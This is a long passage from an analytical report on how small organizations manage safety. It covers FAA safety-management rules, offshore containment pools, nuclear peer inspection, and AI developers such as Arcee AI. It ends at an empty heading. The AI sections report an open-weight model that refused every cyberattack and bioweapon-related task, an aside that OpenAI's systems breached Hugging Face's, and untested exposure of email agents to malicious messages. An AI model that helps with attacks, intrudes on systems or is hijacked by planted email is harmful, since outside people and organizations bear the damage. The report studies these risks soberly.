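The example also doesn't show what happens when the owner disagrees. Part 5 makes one person responsible for safety but gives nobody inside the company the power to overrule that person. Stockton Rush, who controlled OceanGate's money, staff and dives, would have fit the description of an accountable executive well.

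### What a single pilot can skip

Part 5 waives 13 provisions for a company in which one pilot does everything needed for safe flight, including fueling, flight planning and arranging maintenance. The FAA removed duties that make little sense without a second person. A lone pilot doesn't need a confidential reporting system, for instance, because the same person would write the reports and receive them. The waiver also covers:

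- policies on employee reporting and discipline
- the safety responsibilities of other managers and employees
- communicating the safety policy and other safety information to staff
- delegating authority and assigning duties in an emergency
- keeping records of safety communications.

The other duties still apply to a lone pilot, who must have a written safety policy, analyze and control hazards, audit the operation and investigate incidents. The audit isn't an independent check, because the pilot is reviewing their own flying. The pilot must keep records of each risk analysis for as long as the resulting control is relevant, and records of safety assurance for at least five years. The pilot must also warn other organizations, such as an airport or repair station, about hazards they could fix, but doesn't have to keep a copy of the warning.

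The waiver is narrow. It excludes a ten-person company and probably also a pilot whose only employee fuels the helicopter.

### Costs and benefits

The FAA estimates that the rule will cost $47.4 million a year in total. Its estimates for individual operators depend on fleet size.

| Aircraft | Cost to set up | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | $8,100–$41,180 | $4,730–$42,580 |
| 10–49 | $45,750–$224,180 | $47,310–$231,820 |
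| 50–99 | $228,750–$452,930 | $236,550–$468,370 |
| 100–500 | $457,500–$2,287,510 | $473,100–$2,365,510 |

The FAA estimates that a safety management system costs operators with up to nine aircraft 0.1–0.4% of revenue a year. The share is higher for the smallest tour companies, at 1.8% of one year's revenue to set up the system and 1.1% of revenue a year to run it.

The estimated annual cost is about $4,730 per aircraft, whether a company has one aircraft or 500. The FAA collected costs from a small number of companies that already had a system, calculated an average per aircraft and multiplied it by the size of each fleet. One would expect a small operator to pay more per aircraft to run a system because some costs are fixed, but estimates made this way can't show whether it does.

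They also leave out the cost of fixing hazards the system finds. Phoenix Air Group, an operator that already had a system, told the FAA that some fixes had cost nothing, while others had cost hundreds of thousands of dollars per aircraft and kept the aircraft on the ground for weeks.

The FAA didn't put a dollar value on the benefits. Charter and commuter operators had 215 accidents from 2015 to 2019, and tour operators had 33. The agency reviewed the accidents that caused death or serious injury and judged that a safety management system could have reduced the risk of 39 of them, but it said the probability that a system would have done so was uncertain.

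Charter, commuter and tour operators will pay about $42 million of the rule's annual cost. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the rule would have to prevent about four deaths a year to cover this. Accidents on these flights killed about 27 people a year, so that is roughly one death in six. Counting injuries and wrecked aircraft would lower the target, and counting the cost of fixing hazards would raise it.

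### Objections from small operators

The National Air Transportation Association (NATA), which represents charter companies, complained that nobody had run a pilot program to test the idea on small operators. The business aviation association NBAA (2023) called Part 5 "very prescriptive" and said some operators would find it difficult to implement. The NBAA also warned that similar rules elsewhere had forced companies to hire full-time staff or contractors.

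The FAA replied that Part 5 requires certain processes but leaves the methods to the operator, so notebooks, whiteboards and email are fine. It had proposed deleting a sentence that says a safety management system must suit the size and complexity of the company, because it thought the point was obvious. After the complaints, it kept the sentence.

LifeFlight of Maine, an air ambulance operator, said its costs so far had been about three times the FAA's estimate and that medical insurers would not reimburse them. The FAA answered that LifeFlight had not given enough detail to check the figure, and pointed to the extra year for compliance. That year spreads out the cost of setting up a safety management system but does not reduce the annual cost.

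NATA also argued that confidential reporting becomes impossible as a company gets smaller. The FAA admitted it was harder but said even small companies could adopt formal policies on confidentiality and reprisals. However, a policy against reprisals won't protect a pilot unless somebody can enforce it against the owner.

NBAA also objected to the code of ethics, arguing that a company has to make a profit and can't put safety above everything else. The FAA agreed that no operator can remove all risk, but insisted that safety must come first when it conflicts with other goals. Congress had required the code only for certain manufacturers, and the FAA chose to extend it to everyone. Such a statement is easy to add, so it is poor evidence of how a company behaves.

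Southwest Safaris (2023), a single-pilot charter and tour business that opened in 1974, strongly opposed applying the rule to companies like it. The FAA had considered excluding charter operators that use only one pilot in command and tour companies that make fewer than 100 flights a year. It estimated that this would exempt 925 operators and save $4.6 million a year. Only one of the 35 charter and commuter accidents on the FAA's list involved an operator that would have been excluded.

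The FAA rejected the exclusion because passengers expect a safe flight regardless of how many pilots the company employs. That expectation is a good reason to hold a lone pilot to a high safety standard, but it isn't evidence that a management system helps a lone pilot meet it.

### Weak evidence on accidents

Several commenters asked for studies showing that safety management systems reduce accidents, and the FAA acknowledged that such studies are lacking. It had some encouraging reports from companies in its voluntary program. One company said its managers now acted on high-risk problems within hours. But only 45 charter and commuter operators had joined by October 2023, and the companies that volunteered probably cared more about safety to begin with.

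A consultancy told the FAA that operators at the highest level of an international business aviation standard had gone 20 years without a fatal accident. The FAA couldn't confirm this. Even if it's true, their safety management systems may not be the reason, because an operator has to be well run to reach that level.

Having a safety management system on paper is not enough. In January 2020, a charter helicopter crashed in Calabasas, California, killing nine people. The operator had a safety management system, but the NTSB found that it lacked a documented policy and safety assurance evaluations. Investigators recommended that the company join the FAA's voluntary program, but it declined.

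The crash fits the NTSB's view that operators need a complete safety management system and that the government should require one. It also fits the more skeptical view that these systems work mainly in companies that already want them to, since a legal deadline can make an operator write a policy but can't make the owner use it. The Experimental Aircraft Association's *FAA Releases Final Safety Management System Rule* quotes the association's comments calling these systems "an excellent tool when organizations fully embrace it."

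Accident data from after the 2027 deadline may not settle the question either. A charter or commuter operator has an accident about once every 43 years on average, so no single company can tell from its own accidents whether its system works. If the rule cut these accidents by 10%, the total over five years would fall from 215 to about 194. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that large between two five-year periods.

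NATA had asked for a staggered schedule of at least five years for small carriers. If the FAA had agreed and assigned the dates at random, researchers could have compared operators that had started and those still waiting, much as California's random inspections let researchers measure how inspections affected injuries. Because all existing operators have the same deadline, researchers will have to rely on weaker comparisons.

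### Shared tools and reports

A small operator can build its safety management system from existing materials. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Aviation Service Providers* (2024), the agency's guidance on the rule, has an appendix of examples for small operators and worksheets that cover most of the risk management requirements. Operators can also use the federally funded Web-Based Analytical Technology platform, which has tools for analyzing risks, collecting employees' reports and sharing data. Basic access is free.

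Consultants can build an operator's safety management system and run parts of it. But the accountable executive can't hand that role to a contractor, and the operator remains responsible for complying with the rule.

Operators can share the work of handling reports too. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, a company signs an agreement with the FAA that lets certain groups of employees voluntarily report safety problems. The company can use the program as its confidential reporting system for those employees.

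Part 5 itself does less to spread warnings between operators. In one of the FAA's examples, an air ambulance company investigates a near crash and finds that the helicopter's terrain alarm is sometimes barely audible. The company must tell the alarm's manufacturer, which could fix the fault. It doesn't have to tell other operators that use the same alarm, because they don't contribute to the safety of its flights.

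Confidentiality law also limits what the FAA collects. Companies that both design and build an aircraft must send the agency a summary of their employees' reports every six months. The FAA didn't extend this duty to charter operators, because the law protects only the manufacturers' summaries from public release. Making a report mandatory can remove the protection it would have had if it were voluntary. When an operator has to warn the FAA about a hazard, the public can request the warning under freedom of information law, although the FAA would remove trade secrets before releasing it.

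The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976, avoids some of these problems. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers send reports to NASA, which removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. A pilot at a four-person company can therefore describe a mistake without going through the owner, and pilots at other small companies can learn from it.

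## Shared emergency equipment and peer review: offshore wells, nuclear plants and chemicals

Sharing reports of mistakes is cheap, but small companies sometimes need emergency equipment that none of them could afford alone. Oil companies drilling in deep water had this problem after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010. Its well spilled more than 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico over 87 days, according to *Interior Has Strengthened Its Oversight of Subsea Well Containment* (2012), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO. BP, which operated the well, failed many times to stop the flow before it succeeded with a capping stack.

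A capping stack is a set of valves about nine meters tall that weighs about 100 tons. A ship lowers it onto a damaged well, and the crew slowly closes the valves until the oil stops. If closing the well completely might burst it, pipes can carry some of the oil up to ships instead. Few capping stacks existed in 2010, and a company that drilled only occasionally had little reason to build one.

The government suspended some offshore drilling after the accident. In November 2010, a month after the suspension ended, the regulator, BOEMRE, announced that it would check whether deepwater operators (the companies in charge of the wells) could get and use equipment to contain a blowout, an uncontrolled flow from a well. BOEMRE's guidance, *Approval Requirements for Activities*, describes the lack of such equipment as the main deficiency in operators' spill plans.

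Operators could share the equipment instead of owning it. By early 2012, every operator that had received a permit under the new policy had a contract with at least one of two new nonprofit pools.

### Two ways to build a pool

Four of the largest oil companies, ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell and ConocoPhillips, founded the Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC). They committed $1 billion to the initial costs, with maintenance and ship contracts extra, according to ConocoPhillips' *New Oil Spill Containment System to Protect Gulf of Mexico*. By March 2011 MWCC had ten members, each with an equal share and an equal vote, according to a company presentation (Massey, 2011). Split equally, $1 billion would come to $100 million per member. A company that can't afford to join can pay MWCC to cover a single well.

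Smaller operators set up a second pool in December 2010 with Helix, an offshore services company whose ships had helped to stop the BP spill. The pool, now called HWCG, arranged to call on Helix's ships rather than build its own fleet, and the ships could do other work between emergencies. Kratz (2011), Helix's chief executive, told Congress in April 2011 that 23 companies had joined and that the regulator had granted six drilling permits based on the system.

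HWCG pays Helix an annual retainer. Under a contract that took effect in 2021, HWCG members got credit against the retainer for each day they used one of two Helix ships, according to Helix Energy Solutions' *Helix Announces New Contract for Fast Response System*. Neither pool appears to publish what its members pay, so it is hard to say how much cheaper HWCG is for a small operator.

Wood Group Kenny's *Subsea Capping Stack Technology Requirements* (2016), a study for the regulator, describes both pools in detail.

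| | MWCC | HWCG |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 10 | 16 |
| People | About 70 staff and 100 trained reservists | 12 people promised by each member |
| Capping stacks | Three, owned by the pool | Two, owned by Helix and an engineering company |
| Ships | Two capture vessels of its own | Vessels from Helix and other contractors |
| Capacity per day | 100,000 barrels of liquid | 130,000 barrels of oil |

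*Position in 2016.*

The smaller operators' pool had at least as much stated capacity, though MWCC could also store 700,000 barrels in each of its ships. The difference between dedicated and borrowed ships is also smaller than it looks, because MWCC's two ships normally transfer oil between tankers and need five to eight days to reach the company's base for conversion.

A capping stack stored on the Gulf coast typically reaches a well in 24 to 48 hours, but installing it takes longer. In 2013, regulators tested HWCG by having one of its members, Noble Energy, lower a capping stack to the seabed about 1,500 meters down. This took less than six days, including a delay for bad weather. In testimony to Congress, HWCG contrasted that with the nearly 90 days BP had needed. At the average flow rate of the 2010 spill, six days would have released about 340,000 barrels instead of 4.9 million. A drill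 is easier than a real response, though, because after a blowout crews may first have to cut wreckage away from the well.

HWCG had 24 members when GAO examined it and only 16 members four years later. If members split a fixed retainer equally, losing a third of them raises each remaining member's share by half. A pool of small companies is vulnerable to this because some will go bankrupt, merge or stop drilling.

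### Why operators joined

Representatives of both pools told GAO that the industry would mobilize everything it had if there were another disaster like Deepwater Horizon. But an operator that expects its rivals to rescue it can free-ride, saving the membership fee while still getting most of the benefit. Requiring operators to have a contract for containment equipment before they could get a drilling permit largely solved this problem.

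The permit rule doesn't explain everything, because the four large companies made their $1 billion pledge in July 2010, four months before the regulator's announcement. But the government had already suspended drilling, so they had seen how one company's accident could stop the others from working.

Smaller operators were more hesitant. They worried about paying for a system before they knew what the regulator would accept, according to a presentation by Heijermans for Helix. Kratz also called this uncertainty a major obstacle to getting operators to pay. Helix had a commercial interest in a quick decision, but the complaint is believable because a small company can't easily spend millions on equipment that the regulator may not accept.

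Pooling also made technical sense. The connections on top of subsea wells are mostly standard, and engineers can change the fitting on a capping stack for wells that differ. The same stack can therefore serve many companies, as long as it can withstand the depth and pressure.

Operators also rarely need a capping stack at the same time. Suppose 24 operators each have a one in 1,000 chance per year of a blowout that ties up a capping stack for three months. An operator with its own stack would use it about once in 1,000 years. A shared stack would be used about once in 42 years, and two operators would need it at the same time only about once in 7,000 years. These figures are invented and assume that blowouts are independent. A hurricane or a defective part used on many wells could cause several at once, which is a good reason for a pool to have more than one stack.

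Competitors who cooperate also have to consider antitrust law. In June 2011, the venture behind MWCC updated its filings with the US authorities under a law that can limit what antitrust plaintiffs recover to their actual losses (Justia, 2011).

### What a pool leaves to its members

JPT's *Cooperative Containment Groups* explains that the operator stays in charge of the response after a blowout. The pools supply general plans and equipment, but the operator has to adapt the plans to its own well. The pools don't always provide a ship to carry the capping stack, so the operator may also have to hire one. Even a small operator therefore needs people who understand the well and can make decisions quickly.

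A capping stack also does not prevent a blowout. A faster response on the seabed would not have saved the eleven people who died on Deepwater Horizon, and the companies involved had plenty of specialists. Halliburton supplied the cement for the well. Its managers let the job continue even though the mixture had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the report by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill.

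One shared tool did help with prevention. The regulator and the industry developed software to check whether a well could withstand the pressure if a capping stack closed it. By early 2012, operators had strengthened their well designs at least 12 times because of the results. The regulator reviews each analysis and sometimes has more geological data than the operator, so a small company gets a check it might not be able to do itself.

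Government checks on the pools were weak at first. The regulator had watched tests of the capping stacks, but GAO found that it had no regular schedule for inspecting them. It had run only two unannounced drills that included a subsea blowout, so most operators had never been through such a drill. Its staff reviewed containment plans with a one-page checklist. One item was whether a plan dealt adequately with debris, but the checklist did not define "adequately".

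The rules later became more specific. As of January 2025, the regulation published by FindLaw required operators to have critical parts of capping stacks tested every quarter and pressure-tested about twice a year in front of an independent third party. Operators also had to contact the regulator if their approved equipment went out of service.

Anderson, Cohen and colleagues wanted outside experts to review MWCC continually, according to *Managing Risk through Liability, Regulation, and Innovation*, a summary of their work by the research institute Resources for the Future. They pointed out that MWCC's planned system would not have contained the 1979 Ixtoc I spill and questioned whether containment technology would keep up as companies drilled deeper. The technology has kept up to some extent, as HWCG's *Response Approach* now lists a capping stack built for 20,000 pounds per square inch,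 a third more than the strongest available in 2012.

Sharing costs equally creates another problem, because a careless operator pays the same as a careful one. *Deepwater Drilling*, another study from Resources for the Future, considers risk-based fees as one way to encourage a better safety culture. Such fees would require someone to judge how risky each company is.

### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

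The American nuclear industry has an organization that makes such judgments. After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO inspects each plant about every two years, in addition to inspections by the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The National Commission's chapter describes how this worked in 2010, when 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

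An inspection team has about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, another third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies just for that visit. They study the plant's data for two weeks and then spend two weeks on site, where they watch how people work and test the operators in a simulator. They avoid checklists because they don't want staff to aim only at satisfying a list. A company with a single plant can learn a lot from its visitors and from lending its own staff to inspect other plants.

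INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. At a private annual meeting, its president reads out every plant's grade to the 26 chief executives. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain the grade at the meeting. About 40% of plants got a 1, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 leads to a shutdown, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

Nuclear companies also face financial pressure. They insure their plants against damage through an insurer they own together, and plants with better INPO grades pay lower premiums. No company had ever left INPO, but one that did would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably lose its cover.

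The companies are also liable for one another's accidents. If an accident causes more than $300 million of damage to others, the whole industry shares the cost of claims, up to a limit of more than $10 billion. Oil and Gas Investor's *Oil Spill Liability Solution* attributes the creation of INPO to this arrangement, while the National Commission attributes it to the accident at Three Mile Island. Both probably mattered, since the accident showed companies how badly a plant could fail and the shared liability gave them a reason to care about the safety of plants they didn't own.

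INPO's influence also depends on the government. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but the plant shut down only when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it to. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peer pressure worked, but it took more than three years and the help of a regulator that could close the plant.

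The industry has far fewer emergency reactor shutdowns than it did in the 1980s. INPO may have contributed to the decline, but government regulation and plant equipment also changed, and there was no group of similar American plants outside INPO for comparison.

Inspection is expensive even when companies share it. In 2010, INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million, roughly $950,000 per reactor. Unlike a capping stack, an inspection team is in constant use, so each new plant adds to the cost. The savings come mainly from sharing experts whom a company with one plant couldn't keep busy all year. INPO also matches industry salaries, which helps it recruit people who know as much as those they inspect.

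### Responsible Care and free-riding

The chemical industry relied more on promises. After a 1984 leak in Bhopal, India, caused one of the worst industrial disasters in history, Canadian chemical companies developed a program called Responsible Care. Trade associations in 53 countries later adopted it. Members promise to improve their health, safety and environmental performance, but at first they faced no penalty if they didn't.

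*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to test whether the promises made a difference. American chemical companies that had joined improved no faster than those that had not.

Free-riding is a plausible explanation. The public usually can't tell which chemical companies are careful, so a better reputation for the industry benefits all of them. A member that does the minimum saves money and still gets to use the program's name. Companies with the worst records may have the most to gain from joining.

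The study measured emissions, so it doesn't show whether the program prevented accidents like Bhopal. Non-members may also have copied members' improvements, in which case the study understates the program's benefit.

The National Commission was more favorable, citing research suggesting that Responsible Care works mainly through peer pressure, with executives from leading companies pressing others to comply at industry meetings. By the time of the Commission's report, the American trade association could also expel members that broke the rules. But an expelled company can keep making chemicals, while an oil company can't get a permit to drill without containment equipment. Peer pressure is also easier to apply to 26 chief executives who hear one another's grades than across an industry as varied as chemicals.

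Voluntary programs can do harm if they lead a government not to act. American power companies opposed federal rules on coal ash, a toxic waste from burning coal, and offered a voluntary plan instead. The Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating it. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash.

### When sharing helps a small company

Shared services help small companies most when the companies can't operate without them. The drilling permit created this requirement for the containment pools, and insurance came close to creating one for INPO. Without such pressure, the companies that most need help can stay away, just as some small employers avoid free safety advice.

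The members also need to have similar problems. One capping stack fits many wells, and an engineer from one nuclear plant can recognize a fault at another. Companies with very different hazards would each need their own equipment or specialists, so a pool would save them much less. Emergency equipment is also easier to share because it sits idle most of the time. A testing team that every member needs before every product launch could quickly have a long waiting list.

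Small companies can afford to take part if fees reflect how much they use or how much risk they add. MWCC charges non-members by the well, and INPO charges by the reactor. Paying an equal share of the cost of a billion-dollar system would have kept most small operators out. HWCG gave them an alternative because it could meet the same legal requirement with existing ships.

Sharing hides bad practice when outsiders can see who has joined but not what the members do. An oil company could hold a containment contract and have nobody who knew how to use the equipment. An unannounced drill would expose this within hours, because its staff would have to make the calls, find a ship and explain how they would close their own well.

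## Arcee AI: thirty people and a 400-billion-parameter model

More than half of the 66 people who worked on Trinity Large, the biggest model Arcee AI has trained, were employees of other companies. Sirovatka and colleagues name 29 contributors from Arcee, nearly the whole company, 30 from DatologyAI, which prepared the training data, and seven from Prime Intellect, which managed the computers.

Mark McQuade founded Arcee in 2023, and at first it adapted other companies' models for its customers. By 2025, American companies were publishing fewer strong models and some of Arcee's large customers couldn't use Chinese ones, so McQuade decided that Arcee should train its own.

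Arcee had raised just under $50 million and had $30 million left. It spent 65–70% of its capital on the effort, according to *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026). When Trinity Large came out in January 2026, VentureBeat put the cost of the 33-day training run at about $20 million. But Arcee now says $20 million paid for its entire 2025 lineup, including salaries and data, so the run must have cost less.

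Raising more money was hard at first. McQuade said almost every leading venture capital firm had turned Arcee down, according to 凤凰网科技's *美媒揭美国AI最尴尬一幕* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal article. In September 2026, Arcee raised at least $150 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion. In June, it had only 30 employees, 14 of them in research, according to AI Engineer's *Local Models*.

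### Training with no time to spare

Trinity Large is a "mixture of experts" model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router picks four of them for each token. As a result, only 13 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters are active for any one token. This makes the model much cheaper to train and run, and lowers the training compute that counts toward legal thresholds.

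In the first runs on the cluster of 2,048 GPUs (the chips that do the training), the router sent more and more tokens to a few experts, others collapsed, and the model stopped improving. The team tried several fixes, but each worked only for a while. With very little time left, the team made six changes at once, and the next run was stable. Nobody knows which changes mattered, and a bug had initially switched off one of the six.

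This was a reasonable way to rescue an expensive run, and Sirovatka and colleagues describe it candidly. But the shortage of time also affected post-training, which matters more for safety because it is when developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Arcee had used most of its time on the cluster for the earlier stage, in which the model learns to predict text, so post-training was "relatively light". The first chat version, Preview, got instruction training on 20 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the 17 trillion in the main run.

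The team monitored the run closely for breakdowns, with an alert that went off if three minutes passed without a completed training step. Sirovatka and colleagues don't describe any monitoring for dangerous behavior or any way of isolating the model while it practiced tasks. Such precautions matter less while a model is only predicting text, but Arcee later trained a version called Thinking to use software tools and carry out long tasks.

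### What Arcee published about safety

Arcee AI has released four versions of Trinity Large, each with a model card. *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* and *Trinity-Large-Base* are raw models, which predict text but have not been trained to follow instructions. *Trinity-Large-Preview* and *Trinity-Large-Thinking* are meant for ordinary use.

| Version | Training | Capability scores | Safety scores | Known limitations |
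|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueBase | 10 trillion tokens | 16 | None | Four |
| Base | 17 trillion tokens | 12 | None | The same four |
| Preview | Base plus light instruction training | 4 | None | None listed |
| Thinking | Base plus training in reasoning and tool use | 9 | None | None listed |

Neither the cards nor the technical report mentions external testing, how often the models refuse harmful requests, or tests of whether they help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The closest thing to a safety warning is the first limitation on the cards of the two raw models, which few people will use directly: "Not aligned for safety, helpfulness, or conversational tone." Arcee recommends Thinking for agents that sort email and schedule meetings but doesn't report whether a malicious email could take control of such an agent.

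Even the warnings look hastily written. The Base card lists a lack of training on long texts as a limitation, but also describes the training that extended the model to long texts. Arcee probably copied its list of limitations from TrueBase, where it was correct.

Arcee filtered its training data, but apparently for reasons other than safety. VentureBeat reports that a "tremendous effort" went into excluding copyrighted books and material with unclear licensing, which attracted business customers worried about lawsuits. DatologyAI selected text for quality and gave the model more code, math and science in the later stages of training. Sirovatka and colleagues don't mention removing instructions for making malware or growing pathogens.

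Arcee may have done safety work that it hasn't published. In a 2025 funding announcement, it promised customers "real-time GuardRails" and protection for personal data. Stronger models generated part of Preview's instruction data, so Preview may also have learned from it to refuse some harmful requests. But customers can't judge any of this from what Arcee has published.

Trinity Large may not need as much testing as the strongest models. At its release in April 2026, the Thinking version almost matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on PinchBench, a test of agents, with 91.9% against 93.3%. But it was well behind on graduate-level science questions (76.3% against 89.2%) and on fixing software (63.2% against 75.6%), and the best closed models have since improved a lot. Trinity Large probably doesn't count as a capable model in the sense that matters here. That would be a fair reason to run fewer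 dangerous-capability tests, but Arcee could have explained it in a paragraph.

A weaker model can still cause problems if enough people use it. According to NVIDIA, Preview processed 3.37 trillion tokens in its first two months through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. That made it the most-used open model in the United States.

### Releasing a raw model

A raw model has not been trained to refuse. If someone gives it the opening of a bomb-making guide, it will continue the text as well as its training allows. Arcee left safeguards to whoever builds on TrueBase and Base when it published them, and it can't check whether those developers add any.

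The raw versions probably add less danger than this suggests, because a user with the weights can also train the refusals out of a finished model. Publishing the weights of any strong version was therefore the more important decision. Someone who wants help with a crime would probably start with Thinking, which already follows instructions and knows more. Thinking scored 83.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 66.0% for Base and 51.6% for TrueBase. Arcee also warns that the raw models take a lot of computing and expertise to adapt.

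Developers have to apply most safeguards for open weights before release. They can test the model, decide not to publish it, or keep dangerous material out of the training data. Only filtering the data leaves a safeguard inside a raw model, because the model can't repeat material it never learned. A determined user could still teach the model that material with further training.

Arcee no longer controls every copy of Trinity Large. Another account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, CollectionStudio, hosts a copy called *Trinity-Large-Base*, and nobody can count the private copies. Arcee advertises the permanence of open weights as a benefit, promising that every model it ships is "permanent and portable". A bank that builds its software on Trinity doesn't have to worry that the supplier will raise the price or shut the model down.

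Ownership is central to Arcee's case for open weights. In the launch announcement for Thinking, quoted by VentureBeat, chief technology officer Lucas Atkins wrote that developers and companies need models they can "inspect, post-train, host, distill, and own". A defense company, for example, may be unable to send its data to another firm's servers. Arcee also argues that TrueBase helps with audits, because researchers can compare it with the finished versions to see which behaviors came from the original text and which Arcee added later. A company in a regulated industry can start from TrueBase and add its own rules instead of inheriting Arcee's.

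The release does help researchers, since developers rarely publish such an early checkpoint of a model this large. The audit argument is weaker. An auditor with the weights can test what the model does but can't read the trillions of tokens it learned from. Customers will also mostly look for problems that affect their own business, such as wrong answers about loans, and nobody pays them to check whether the model could help a stranger attack a hospital.

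### Large companies with failing grades

Arcee's small size may not fully explain its thin safety reporting, since several much larger companies also do badly in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. The summer edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection.

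The institute's staff collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026 and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
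| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

*Scores are on a scale from 0 to 4.3.*

xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral are all far larger than Arcee, and all three failed. The institute advised DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a safety framework, and told xAI to build a substantial safety team. These companies could afford to do both. Size doesn't explain the order at the top either, since Google and Meta have far more staff than Anthropic but scored lower.

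The index can't show that being small is harmless, because it includes no small companies. The institute chose companies mainly by how well their models ranked on a public leaderboard, which left Arcee out. The grades are evidence that a large staff is not enough to produce good safety reporting, but a small staff could still make good reporting harder.

The grades also partly measure openness. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little, and that it can't verify what companies tell it. It couldn't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely publish this. Safety culture is also hard to measure from what companies disclose.

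The five companies that answered the survey all scored higher than the four that didn't. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering also gave the experts more evidence and was itself an indicator. Another indicator was whether a company had endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could have careful engineers and still reject that position. These problems make small differences between scores unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

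### A model that refused nothing

Testing a model directly avoids some of these problems. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In hacking and biology, GLM-5.2 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by just a few months, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the tasks involving cyberattacks or potentially dangerous biology. Claude refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

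Z.ai is also much larger than Arcee. It had answered the institute's survey, but it published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. The institute found Z.ai more open than its Chinese competitors, yet the company released a strong model with little resistance to misuse.

The test has limits too. SaferAI can't have fully compared the two models' hacking abilities, because Claude didn't complete the cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 is also only one model, so its result can't be used to estimate how often large developers neglect refusals. Refusing everything isn't ideal either, because defenders need help with some of the same tasks. When OpenAI's systems breached Hugging Face's, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a hospital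 can't change tactics in a week as a criminal group can.

### What size can explain

Some safety tests are hard for a team of thirty to run. To measure whether a model helps beginners plan a biological attack, for instance, a company has to recruit participants, compare those who use the model with those who don't, and find biologists to judge the results. Arcee had little time or money for such a study in 2025. It might have found help through the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which lists Arcee as a partner and connects 17 national laboratories, some with expertise in biological and nuclear hazards.

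Measuring refusals is much easier. The institute used several existing safety benchmarks, including two from Stanford. Arcee was already running a long list of capability tests, so adding a safety benchmark would have taken little extra work, and writing down which hazards the team had considered would have taken even less. Thinking Machines Lab bought outside tests for its first model.

Arcee's priorities therefore explain better than its size why it published no safety results. Customers cared about copyright and performance, so Arcee worked on both and told them about it. It had less commercial reason to report how its models might harm people who weren't customers. Lack of time better explains the light post-training, which Arcee itself blamed on its limited time on the cluster.

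Arcee's next large model will help distinguish between these explanations, because the company raised at least three times as much in its September funding round as it had raised before. If money and time were the main obstacles, the next model card should include refusal scores and some account of dangerous capabilities. If it again reports only capability scores, a lack of money would be a weak explanation.

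## Thinking Machines Lab: buying safety tests from outside

Before releasing its first model, Thinking Machines Lab had raised about forty times as much money as Arcee, and it spent some of that money on safety tests by outside organizations. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded the company in February 2025. Axios reported that it raised $2 billion that year at a $12 billion valuation. In September 2026, it was in talks to raise another $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026).

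TrueUp, a site that tracks technology companies, lists 110 employees at Thinking Machines Lab, up 164% in a year, which implies about 42 a year earlier. The company is therefore at the upper limit of what counts as a small AI team and may already be past it.

It has also lost many of its first employees. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that several key people returned to OpenAI within about a week in January 2026. By the middle of the year, roughly a third of the 42-person founding team had left, according to FutureSearch. If both counts are right, about three-quarters of the staff joined after the founding team, so the company can't rely on everyone remembering why it made a decision.

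Thinking Machines Lab hasn't published how many people work on safety. According to Contrary Research, co-founder Lilian Weng had been a vice president of research at OpenAI with a focus on safety. At the end of July 2026, the company was still recruiting for its safety team.

### The company's own tests

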